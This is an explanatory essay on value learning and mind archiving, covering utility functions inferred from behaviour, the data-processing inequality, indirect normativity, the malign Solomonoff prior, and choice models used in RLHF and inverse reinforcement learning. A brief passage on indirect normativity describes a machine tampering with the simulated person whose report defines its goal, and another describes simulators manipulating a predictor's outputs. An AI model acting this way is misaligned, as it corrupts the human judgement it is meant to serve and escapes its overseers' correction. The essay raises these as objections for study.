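# Whether human values can be stored as observations, and what is lost when a utility function is learned from behaviour

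## What is recorded, what is inferred, and what could be lost

Value learning means inferring what people want from data about them, most often their choices, so that a machine can act on the result. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Some people who hope to outlast their own deaths have a related idea, that a thorough enough record of someone's life would let a later machine rebuild her, values included. Both projects use observations to work out what a person values. People disagree about whether observations contain enough information to do this, and about what is lost when a researcher condenses them into a set of numbers.

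Suppose a woman has two job offers. Job A pays better but would take her to another city. Job B is near her parents and interests her more. She has read both contracts, visited both offices and talked it over with friends, but she has not made up her mind. On Monday she tells her sister that she will probably take A. On Wednesday she writes an email accepting B and leaves it in her drafts. Both offers lapse on Friday, and that afternoon she signs the contract for A.

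The signed contract doesn't show which of several states of mind she was in. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a similar case, in which a traveller goes to Lisbon when he could have gone to Barcelona. The trip would look the same whether he had preferred Lisbon all along, had no preference and picked arbitrarily, or started without a preference and reasoned his way into one.

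### Records, minds and functions

Four things in this story are easy to run together.

- The sensory record is what reached her: the look of the two offices, the sound of the interviews, the text of the contracts, without her reactions to any of it.
- The behavioural record is what she said and did, together with the situation in which she did it: the remark to her sister, the unsent email, the signature a few hours before the deadline.
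- Her mind is whatever turned those inputs into those actions. Neither record contains it directly.
- The utility function is something that another party computes from the behavioural record afterwards. It gives job A one number and job B another.

An archive here is any store of sensory or behavioural records that someone keeps so that values can be inferred from it later. In *Digital Immortality*, Alexey Turchin distinguishes passive collection, which is constant recording, from active collection, which means running tests on oneself and writing self-descriptions. In an essay for IEET, he calls video-recording everything one does the most popular approach and contrasts it with his own project of describing himself from inside, which he began at sixteen with association tables, drawings and a list of everyone he knew. A camera on the woman's coat would mostly capture what she saw, while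 a diary would capture what she thought about it.

In either case, the mind has to be reconstructed. *Sideloading*, an essay on modelling a person with a language model, describes reconstruction from traces as a reverse task, in which a future superintelligence computes the structure of a mind from its outputs. This is a much larger job than fitting a utility function, which is meant to capture only what the person wants. The same archive could in principle be used for both.

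### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of options. She prefers A to B if she rates A above B, and she is indifferent if she rates them equal. Her ordering of the options is complete if, for every pair, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that, of any two options, the one she prefers gets the higher number, and both get the same number if she is indifferent.

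In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers means anything. If she prefers A, we could assign 2 to A and 1 to B, or 900 and 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that such a function can exist only if the ordering is complete and transitive. Transitive means that anyone who rates A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, rates A at least as high as C. Stronger versions also give meaning to the gaps between numbers, usually based on how a person would choose between lotteries over the options. In both versions, either one job ranks higher or the two tie, so neither version can represent someone with incomplete preferences, who neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them.

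The numbers also leave out reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she does not want the flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but it cannot express that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid the flu. If the woman leans towards A only because the salary would pay for her father's care, a function that ranks A above B omits the fact that would predict her choice once that care was paid for. De Font-Reaulx defends value learning, and his remedy is a richer model of how values depend on one another.

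Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how AI researchers adopted this approach. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its observed actions, on the assumption that people at least approximately maximise that reward. This requires a noise model, an assumption about how choices stray from the utility function. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which people pick better options more often but not always. The same assumption underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their verdicts. *Toward a Theory of Value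 in AI Alignment* (2026) also traces developers' use of preferences as a stand-in for values to the economists' theory of revealed preference.

### Ambitious value learning

Researchers differ in how much they want a learned model of what someone wants to capture. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the two extremes. A narrow system learns that a person is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with that. An ambitious system learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. For the woman with two offers, a narrow assistant would compare rents and book a second visit to office B. An ambitious one would work out which job serves what she ultimately cares about, and might conclude that she should refuse both.

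In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the term its usual definition, which is learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. The aim is to do better than people do. A machine that had a person's utility function could choose on her behalf more wisely than she can, instead of imitating her indecision. Shah is trying to define what the machine ought to do, so he sets practical limits aside and assumes unlimited computing power and data. Researchers may even place a person in any simulated world, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does.

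Even so, Shah described the project largely to argue that it is probably the wrong aim. In the comments on his post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so the simulations might never yield one consistent function. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now, with her real memories. But he conceded that if the objection holds in general, it defeats every scheme in which an AI optimises a person's true utility function, however that function is learned. In a sequel, *What is narrow value learning?*, he adds that we have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that are new to us. The Arbital essay raises a similar doubt about whether there is any unified "what I want" in many of the cases that an ambitious learner would have to settle.

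### The data-processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing tells us about another, supplies a limit on what any such inference can achieve. Write V for the woman's values, B for the behavioural record that they produce, and U for the utility function that someone computes from B. The data-processing inequality is then

I(V; U) ≤ I(V; B).

The utility function carries no more information about her values than the behaviour did. The mutual information I(V; B) is the amount by which learning her behaviour, B, reduces uncertainty about her values, V. Chodrow (2017) explains it with playing cards in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*. Someone guessing a card's suit faces four equally likely answers, which is two bits of uncertainty, or two yes-or-no questions. Learning that the card is red leaves one bit, so the colour carries one bit of information about the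 suit.

The job example works the same way. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the woman does have a settled preference, and that it takes one of four equally likely forms: strongly for A, slightly for A, slightly for B, or strongly for B. Suppose also that the record shows which job she took and how long she hesitated, and that people with slight preferences always hesitate longer. The record then identifies her preference exactly, so I(V; B) is two bits. A program that uses only the signature, and assigns the higher number to the job she took, produces a U that carries one bit of information about V. The strength of her preference cannot be recovered from U alone.

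The proof takes two lines. One can count the information that B and U jointly carry about V in either order:

I(V; B, U) = I(V; U) + I(V; B | U) = I(V; B) + I(V; U | B).

The last term is the information U adds about her values for someone who already has B. It is zero because U was computed from B alone. This leaves I(V; B) = I(V; U) + I(V; B | U), and the inequality follows because mutual information is never negative. The loss is exactly I(V; B | U), the information about her values that someone who already had the utility function could still gain from the raw behaviour.

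That loss is zero when the summary is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it supports exactly the same conclusions about V as the full data (*On the Upper Limit of Separability*, 2017). A one-to-one renaming of the data also leaves mutual information unchanged (*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*), so an archivist can safely use lossless compression. The risk comes from steps that merge different records into one, as when "signed for A at once" and "signed for A on the last afternoon" both become "chose A".

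This is a reason to keep raw records. Each stage of processing can preserve or lose information about a person's values, and discarding the originals makes any loss permanent. The argument is sound, but it does not establish how much is lost or whether the raw record held much about V to begin with. Processing can also make a computation feasible or reduce the effect of noise, as Chodrow notes. The limit applies only when there are no additional sources of information. If the analyst also interviews the woman's sister, U may contain more information about the woman's values than B alone did, though never more than B and the interview together.

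### What the inequality takes for granted

The symbol V stands for something with a definite value, even if nobody knows it. In the arithmetic above, the woman had one of four preferences. But at the start of the story she had not made up her mind, so it is not obvious what V should be for her.

One answer is that V exists anyway. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. On that definition, the woman may already prefer one of the jobs without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap in preference. Some can be resolved in exactly one way, because a complete ordering lies behind them and reflection would find it. Others can be resolved in several ways, which leaves the outcome undetermined, and some cannot be resolved at all. Only the first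 kind guarantees that there is a hidden ranking of A and B that the record could carry information about.

A second answer is to widen V to cover her whole state of mind, with "undecided" as one possible value. The inequality then applies, and it counts against the utility function. She could sign for A with a slight preference for it or with no preference at all. A program that turns the signature into "A is higher" loses this difference, which the draft email might have shown.

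V could also mean the preference she will reach once she has finished thinking. Noël (2026) offers a useful parallel in *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, an essay on AI models that generate images and text by reversing a process of corruption. He pairs the familiar inequality, under which later stages cannot recover what earlier ones destroyed, with the reverse case, in which information appears along the way: "you cannot know about what has not been decided yet". If the woman's eventual preference depends on a conversation she has next month, a record that stops on Friday can be complete and still not determine that preference.

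*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with a system helps to construct people's preferences as well as revealing them. An assistant that questions the woman about salaries for an hour may produce the preference for A that it then records. The inequality still holds in that case, but the information is about a preference that the questioning helped to create.

Part of the disagreement is over what values are. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, surveyed 22 authors and found that most theories fall near one of two poles. Internalist theories hold that values exist hidden in the brain, while behaviourist theories hold that values appear only in behaviour such as choice or approval. The chain from V to B to U fits the internalist picture. For a strict behaviourist, there is no separate V behind the recorded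 behaviour, so the only question left is how faithfully U summarises B.

Three positions divide the field. Some, such as Turchin in *Digital Immortality*, hold that a rich enough record preserves a person's values even if nobody can yet infer them from it. Others, whose approach Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferentist and criticise, hold that a utility function fitted to a person's choices represents what she wants, and that the choices it fails to explain are noise. Critics such as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, hold that some of those choices come from people who have no settled preference, so the fitted function assigns them a preference they had not formed.

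## The view that a rich enough archive preserves a person's values

Much of the view's appeal is that a person only has to record enough of her life for a better-equipped interpreter to work with later. She does not need a theory of values or a method for inferring them from the record. Nobody today knows how to do the interpreting, but future people or machines may know more.

### Traces as constraints on a mind

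In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin describes a plan to have a future superintelligence rebuild a person from her records. He calls this "indirect mind uploading" to distinguish it from scanning a brain directly, and ranks it as plan C, after life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

The reconstruction works by elimination. Each thing a person does counts against every possible mind that would have done something else. If there were 2^k equally likely candidates for the woman's mind, a yes-or-no fact that fits half of them would remove the other half, and k independent facts of this kind would leave one candidate. Thirty such facts would identify one mind out of about a billion. Human minds differ in far more than thirty ways, but archives can also be large. Turchin cites the longest diary ever written, by R. Shields, who made an entry every five minutes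 for decades. Its 35 million words take up 180 megabytes, or about 1.4 billion bits.

A diary doesn't halve the number of people it could describe with every binary digit, because English is repetitive and so are most days. Turchin sorts facts into common, unique and random ones, and ranks them by how much they predict. A common fact, such as a woman wearing a coat in January, rules out almost nobody. A random fact, such as her seat number on the train that morning, is peculiar to her but won't help anyone predict her next choice. A unique fact, such as her once turning down a promotion to stay near her parents, helps more than years of seat numbers.

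For this reason Turchin thinks passive recording is not enough. Two models of the woman might make the same predictions for thousands of ordinary days and differ only on whether she would move away if someone else paid for her father's care. Filming her would show which model is right only if someone did pay, whereas asking her takes a minute, provided she can answer. His protocol for active self-description lasts eight days. The participant gathers existing data, writes about herself, takes tests, films a running commentary on her thoughts and interviews her friends. She then has a session of brain-wave monitoring, spends a day making art, and spends another composing an idealised image of herself. He considers art the best source, because it is unique, valuable and predictive. Researchers have begun to test how well such material predicts people.

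### How close the copy must be

Turchin proposes two standards for calling a reconstruction the same person. Under the strict one, the copy must differ from the original by less than a person changes in a night's sleep. He puts that change, very roughly, at 0.1 per cent of her personal data, which he translates into 99.9 per cent similarity of behaviour. Under the mild standard, the copy may resemble someone who has recovered from an illness but forgotten the past year, as long as she and her friends would still recognise her. He leaves the question of whether the copy would *be* her in some deeper sense to the future superintelligence, and in the meantime his policy is to preserve as much as possible.

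Even the strict standard leaves room for differences in values. A woman torn between two jobs can change her mind overnight, so a copy within the permitted 0.1 per cent could accept job B even though she accepted job A. A copy that met only the mild standard might not know about either offer. Turchin also expects archives to miss a person's last days, because people describe themselves intensively only every few years and passive recording captures less in between. The archive is therefore weakest on the questions she took up most recently. It could meet his standards by preserving someone who could keep thinking about those questions, without containing her answers to them.

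### Why keep the person and not a list of her values

A shorter archive might hold only conclusions about a person, such as that she values her family slightly more than her independence. Value learning depends on there being some summary like this that is much simpler than a whole brain but still predicts a person's choices well. If no such summary exists, emulating the brain would predict them better.

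The opposing argument is that values cannot be separated from the mind that has them. Talking about values is a convenient way to describe behaviour, but behaviour also depends on habit, mood and circumstance. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to give a talk and placed a man who seemed to need help on their route. About 10 per cent of those in a hurry stopped for him, against 63 per cent of those with time to spare. Presumably both groups valued helping people. Being in a hurry was the best predictor of what they did, and a list of their values would have left it out.

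Conflicting motives cause a similar problem. Someone who wants a large flat but dreads debt may rent the same small one for years. An observer who noted "prefers small flats" would have mistaken a compromise between two motives for a value, and would wrongly predict the tenant's choice once she inherited money.

If values and minds are this entangled, extracting the values now is premature because it commits the archive to one description based on today's psychology. A later interpreter with a better theory could replace that description only if the originals survived. The data-processing inequality is one reason to keep the originals, and another is that nobody yet knows which information a good summary would need.

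Turchin thinks long-term storage is feasible, because information is easy to copy and an archive lasts as long as copying outpaces decay. But he does not recommend keeping everything. He argues that a resurrected person would soon discard most of her saved data as she adapted to a changed world, so an archivist who knows in advance what will go unread may choose not to preserve it. This exception is hard to apply, because the archivist would need a theory of values to decide what is safe to discard, and storing observations was meant to avoid the need for one.

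People who hold this view must also accept that if values are descriptions, and different interpreters could describe the same person differently, then the archive does not contain a single set of values. Someone still has to choose among the descriptions. Letting the recorded person choose would at least be less arbitrary.

### Storing the ability to deliberate

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a precise definition. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a goal by describing a process that would arrive at it, without stating the goal. Bostrom discusses the proposal in *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to the book, summarizes it. The simplest version of the construction has four steps.

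1. Record a real person in high resolution: the inputs x₁, …, xₙ that reach her and the outputs y₁, …, yₙ that she produces.
2. Define the person as the simplest program that fits the record. This is the shortest program that, given the inputs up to any moment, returns what she actually did at that moment. Call it p*.
3. Place p* in an imagined setting E, where it has enormous computing power and can make copies of itself, and let it think.
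4. Take the value function that it finally reports as the machine's goal, so that U = p*(E).

Nobody has to run this program. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition fixes n exactly, although no computer could count that far. Mathematicians can still estimate n closely, using a theorem about how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Proponents hope an AI could similarly estimate what the person would conclude, act on that estimate, and keep learning.

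Step 2 stores a policy, a full rule for what the person would do, including in situations she never met. If she had not decided between the two jobs, the program contains no decision. It does contain her biases and whatever made her talk to her sister and draft an email that she did not send. Step 3 then lets those habits operate for centuries. A later proof shows that favouring simple explanations cannot separate a person's values from her irrationality, but this construction does not need to separate them, because it keeps both and lets her try to sort them out.

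She can stay undecided until step 4, which requires a value function. If that means a utility function, it must rank the jobs or score them equally, even if she is still undecided after all that thought. She could avoid this by reporting a goal such as "ask the living woman when the time comes", but nothing in the construction guarantees that she would.

Christiano did not think the proposal solved the problem of controlling AI. He described it as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that a machine could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. ARC, the alignment research organisation he founded, still wants a target of this kind. It lists "something to align to" among the ingredients its programme needs, and asks for a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one.

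### When the simplest program is not the person

Step 2 favours short programs, and the shortest one that fits the record may not be a model of the woman at all. Christiano (2011) raised this worry in *Hazards for formal specifications*, a few months before he published the construction. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour will essentially be that description, and finding it would reveal nothing about the human alone.

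*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists the rival programs. The Solomonoff prior is a rule for prediction that considers every program and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit of length:

weight(p) ∝ 2^(−length of p).

To predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate her and her surroundings. It could also simulate the whole Earth, or the universe from the beginning of time, and look up what she types. Or it could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours, and copy the answer from their simulation. The rule ignores running time, so simulating billions of years of physics to predict one keystroke does not count against a program. If, to use invented numbers, describing her brain from scratch takes a billion binary digits, while the laws of physics and directions for finding her take a million, the program that simulates the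 universe outweighs the one that describes her brain directly by a factor of 2 to the power of 999 million.

All of these programs reproduce her recorded behaviour, so the problem first appears at step 3. The construction has to predict what she *would* do in an imagined setting, but a simulation of the universe computes what she did in the life she had, and it has no obvious place to insert that setting.

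The program with the simulators is worse because the simulators may have aims of their own. Christiano considers a simulator that could control an experiment's results unnoticed because it has far greater resources than the person running it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation that would give such a simulator a motive to do so. People ask a simplicity-based predictor what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year, and they act on the prediction without waiting the year. Whoever controls the program that the predictor favours can influence what those people do.

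Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* recounts a sceptic's reasons and partial change of mind. The sceptic originally thought that if the prior gives substantial weight to the possibility that our world is a simulation whose owners will interfere, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and the supposed attack is only good inference.

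Critics also worried that minds are so fragile that a slightly wrong simulation of a brain would produce nonsense. Defenders replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a faulty model soon predicts something she did not do and can be ruled out. This reply seems right about damaged copies, but it does not help against programs that model the universe or the simulators, since those can match every observation, however long the record is.

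Adjusting the measure of simplicity may fix some of these problems, but Christiano saw no adjustment that would solve them in general. In practice an engineer would probably consider only models of human brains. That restriction relies on judgements that are not in the record, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that each is an ethical decision in disguise. Hunger makes people less charitable and dulls their reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may help ground empathy. The engineer must also decide how long the simulation should run, a question people have thought about far less than right and wrong.

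These are faults in the rule for interpreting the archive, not in the archive itself. A defender of recording can fairly say that someone may find a better rule, but in doing so concedes that the record does not determine its own interpretation.

### Whether to trust the deliberation

Readers of the 2012 proposal raised other objections on AI safety forums. One was that the recorded person must be clever enough, since a fool might make no progress even with centuries to think. Another was that handing moral philosophy to imaginary people on imaginary computers evades the problem. Supporters answered that humanity may be short of time, so it makes sense to focus on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone under less pressure.

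A third objection was that the machine might tamper with the simulated person. If its goal is whatever that person reports, it has an incentive to get them to report something easy to achieve. The proposed safeguard was to let nothing from the machine into the simulation until the people inside understand enough to admit it safely. Under this safeguard, the machine could work out its goal but would have no way to change it.

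Drift is harder to deal with. A person who spends centuries thinking among copies of herself might come to hold values that her present self would find repellent, through social pressure within the group or in ways nobody has foreseen. Some critics conclude that people should settle as many questions of value as they can now and leave the technical ones to their simulated successors. That would mean storing some conclusions, which conflicts with the reasons for keeping the whole person. A later version of the construction tries to reduce the problem by asking what people living in the real world would want, with an AI protecting them, partly because hypothetical people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

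### Feelings as evidence about one's own values

Both Turchin's archive and Christiano's program are meant to preserve someone who can work out what she values. A more specific theory of how people do this is that they hold beliefs about what they value and revise them in light of evidence, much as they revise beliefs about the weather. People often talk as if they could be mistaken about their own values. For example, a man says he thought he wanted to be a lawyer, but now believes the ambition was his father's. In this theory, the evidence is reward, the brain's pleasant or unpleasant response to things. A reward signal is not a value, and a person can decide that a particular feeling does not count as evidence.

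Suppose the woman feels dread when she visits office A. Before the visit, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will dislike the work and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that she is coming down with a fever. Either would certainly cause dread, and nothing else would. The probability of dread is therefore 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Once she feels it, the probability that she dislikes the work rises to 0.30 / 0.44, or about 68 per cent. That evening she takes her temperature and finds that she has a fever. The fever accounts for the dread by itself, so the probability that she dislikes the work falls back to 30 per cent, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

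If people learn their values like this, an archive that stores only what she saw and what she chose omits most of the evidence. It would also need her reactions, matched in time to whatever triggered them, a record of the fever, and some note of which feelings she dismissed and why. This favours active methods. *Digital Immortality* cites William Bainbridge's proposal to record people's emotional reactions to a series of tests, and Turchin's own brain-wave sessions might pick up some of the same signals.

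Even a complete record of a person's feelings could leave it unclear what they value. Some people are horrified by the idea of living in a perfectly convincing simulation, however pleasant, while others see nothing wrong with it if they would never know. Two such people might have had much the same feelings all their lives and differ only in what they think those feelings are evidence of. No further feeling would settle which of them is right, so the archive would also have to preserve their starting assumptions.

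The theory describes how people reason about their values. As its proponents acknowledge, it does not show that there are any facts that make people's beliefs about their values true. Suppose the woman moves for job A and a year later loves the city. She has certainly learned what the city is like, but it doesn't follow that she already valued living there on the Friday she signed. She may have come to like it during the year, after the archive closed.

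One reply is that the archive would still contain the process that produced her liking for the city. On that Friday she already had dispositions that would lead her, in ordinary circumstances, to love the city once she lived there. If every reasonable path led to the same liking, it would do little harm to say that she had valued the city all along. But perhaps a year at job B would have made her just as attached to job B. In that case, her dispositions would lead her to prefer whichever job she took. A perfect archive would preserve those dispositions, but an interpreter who had it would still not know which job to choose for her.

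## The view that a utility function can be fitted to choices, with the rest treated as noise

Value learning infers what a person wants directly from her recorded choices, whereas an archive might preserve everything about her and still leave someone else to decide what she would want. The analyst looks for the utility function that makes her choices most probable and treats the rest as noise. Psychologists devised the method about a century ago, and economists and AI developers now use almost the same formula.

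### From choices to numbers

In *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s. Thurstone assumed that each option has an underlying value, that each judgement adds a random error to it, and that people pick whichever option then comes out higher. As *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* explains, the probability of picking one option over another then depends only on the difference between their underlying values, so researchers cannot infer the absolute level of either from choices.

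Thurstone's errors followed the normal curve. Errors from a slightly different distribution, the extreme-value distribution, give a simpler formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)])).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It is the two-option case of the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of choosing each option is proportional to e^(βU). Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option.

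Suppose a researcher could ask the woman with two job offers which one she would take, 100 times over, with no memory of her earlier answers. She says A 75 times. Write d for the scaled difference β[U(A) − U(B)]. The fit looks for the d that makes her answers most probable, which means maximising

75 ln P + 25 ln(1 − P).

The maximum is at P = 0.75, and solving for d gives ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If she had said A 50 times, d would be ln 1, or 0. Ninety answers for A would give 2.20, and 99 would give 4.60. If she said A every time, no finite number would fit best, because a larger gap would always make the data slightly more probable. With 100 independent answers, the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 1.10 runs from about 0.65 to 1.55.

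The data determine only the product of β and the utility gap. This becomes a serious problem when asking whether behaviour determines a utility function at all.

A single pair of jobs hardly tests the model, since some value of d will match almost any count. A third job makes it more demanding. If the woman also picks B over C 75 times in 100, the two gaps add up to 2.20, so she should pick A over C about 90 times. There are weaker tests that apply whatever the shape of the errors. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, describe one, the triangle inequalities:

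1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Random variation in a person's utilities can explain many inconsistent choices, but not every pattern of them. Any strict ranking of three jobs, A, B and C, agrees with either one or two of the comparisons "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so a person whose ranking varies at random must agree with between 1 and 2 of them on average. Someone who made each of these three choices 80 per cent of the time would average 2.4, which random variation in her utilities could not explain.

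### What the noise term covers

Researchers have never agreed on what the random part stands for. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts psychologists such as Thurstone and Duncan Luce, who treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic, with the economist Daniel McFadden, who assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the randomness comes from what the analyst does not know about her. *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* notes that the two readings are observationally equivalent. The same error term can represent the person's mistakes or a part of her utility that only she can see.

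In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls deriving choice probabilities from the way tastes vary across people. An early application was predicting demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rapid transit system. He argued that this approach was formally equivalent to the older picture of one person choosing repeatedly. A transport planner can accept that equivalence because both interpretations predict the same number of passengers. The difference matters more in a record of one woman's values, because a count of 75 in 100 could come from her wavering or from 100 women of whom 75 firmly want A and 25 firmly want B.

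Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, make a different distinction, between response noise and preference noise. Response noise enters after a person has valued her options, through miscalculation or inattention. Preference noise is variation in the valuing itself, and they list changing attitudes, shifting moods and noise in deliberation among its sources. The basic fit returns 1.10 for any mixture of the two in the woman's 25 answers for B, which could include a slip of the tongue, an evening when she was barely listening, a day when her mother had just phoned, and several mornings when she had not made up her mind.

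Merging the two kinds of noise can reverse the conclusion about a person's attitude to risk. Bhatia and Loomes consider someone choosing between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Her attitude to risk fluctuates evenly around a slightly cautious average, and in their example she favours the safe $5 about 60 per cent of the time. When they add response noise, so that she sometimes slips and picks the option she likes less, she takes the gamble in 53 per cent of her choices. This happens because the gamble looks much better to her when she is feeling bold, so she rarely slips, while the $5 looks only a little better when she is feeling cautious, so she slips often. An analyst who allowed only for slips would conclude that she likes risk.

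### Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models

Most behaviour consists of long sequences of actions, each chosen partly for what it makes possible later. In their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to handle such sequences. They wanted the reward function because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A machine that copied a driver's movements would have nothing to copy on an unfamiliar road, whereas one that had learned how the driver weighs speed against safety could work out what to do there.

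The Boltzmann rule carries over, with U replaced by Q, the total reward a person can expect if she takes an action now and continues sensibly afterwards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had independently reached nearly the same equations. Both fields had to explain why people in the same recorded situation act differently, when a perfect maximiser would almost always have only one best action. Economists added "preference shocks", which the person sees but the observer does not. Machine-learning researchers instead gave the agent a bonus for varying its behaviour. Rawat and Rust find the bonus hard to justify as a description of people, who have no obvious reason to care how random their choices are.

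Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the pairwise formula to judgements about a machine's behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. The contractors could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or say they could not compare them. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the difference between the two clips' total rewards replaced d in the formula. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

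Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The probability of preferring A then becomes 0.9 times the original formula plus 0.05. For the woman's 75 answers in 100, this raises the scaled difference from 1.10 to ln 3.5, or about 1.25. The same answers imply a stronger preference because the analyst attributes more of them to carelessness.

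Contractors could also decline to choose between two clips in two ways. If they answered "equally good", the system recorded half a vote for each clip, which pulls the fitted difference towards 0. If they answered "unable to compare", the system left the comparison out of the database, so their answer had no effect on the reward function.

Developers train chatbots in much the same way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a person who asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single score, then adjusting the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying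 too far from its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as estimates of a latent utility, meaning one that exists but nobody observes directly.

### Variable choice as weak preference

Defenders of the method can reply that it already accounts for indecision, because a person who wavers between two options values them about equally. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, list among the field's robust findings that people choose less predictably, and more slowly, when they rate two options about the same. The fitted function represents that unpredictability as a small difference in utility. If the woman splits her answers evenly and the fitted difference is right, a machine could pick either job for her and leave her at most slightly worse off.

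Experimenters often build this view into their definitions. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, participants chose between two bundles of milkshake, one with a fixed composition and one that the researchers varied. The researchers treated a participant as indifferent between the bundles when she chose each half the time. This procedure can measure precisely how much of one milkshake a person will give up for another, but it assumes that choosing each bundle half the time means valuing them equally.

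The link between consistency and strength of preference also helps models without a utility function. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* modifies rules of thumb that predict a definite choice so that they allow for error, with fewer errors when the preference is stronger. The few earlier rules of this kind had outperformed their deterministic versions.

There is also a theoretical argument for the Boltzmann rule, based on the effort that decisions take. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a result by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun about an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited budget for investigating which are best. The agent's best policy is a Boltzmann policy, and a larger budget corresponds to a higher β. Some apparently irrational choices would then result from a reasonable decision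 to stop investigating.

This is the best argument for treating inconsistency as information about utility, and it is probably right for many everyday choices. But Lee and Pezzulo report that people also choose less predictably and more slowly when they are uncertain how much they value the options. The woman could split her answers evenly because the jobs matter about equally to her, or because she cannot yet tell how much either matters. Her hesitation would not show which explanation is right. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) treat response time as a measure of preference strength, but they too describe slow answers as a sign of "hesitation or uncertainty".

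### Prediction without a function in the head

Someone who doubts that people have utility functions can still use one to model their choices. Economists often claim only that people behave *as if* they were maximising utility. Hess and colleagues point out that a model can successfully predict what a person will choose while misdescribing how she chooses. In their view, random utility models approximate many of the supposed anomalies in human choice closely enough for practical work.

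Utility functions fitted to choices have a good record of prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google Maps trained on 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off considerations such as traffic, distance and scenery. Its function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They also cite a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been among the world's highest, so there was little experience of lower ones. Economists estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of lower taxes. They found that cutting the car tax and raising the fuel tax could leave most Danes better off, increase total tax revenue from cars, and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past behaviour would have helped little, because the question was about conditions that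 had never existed.

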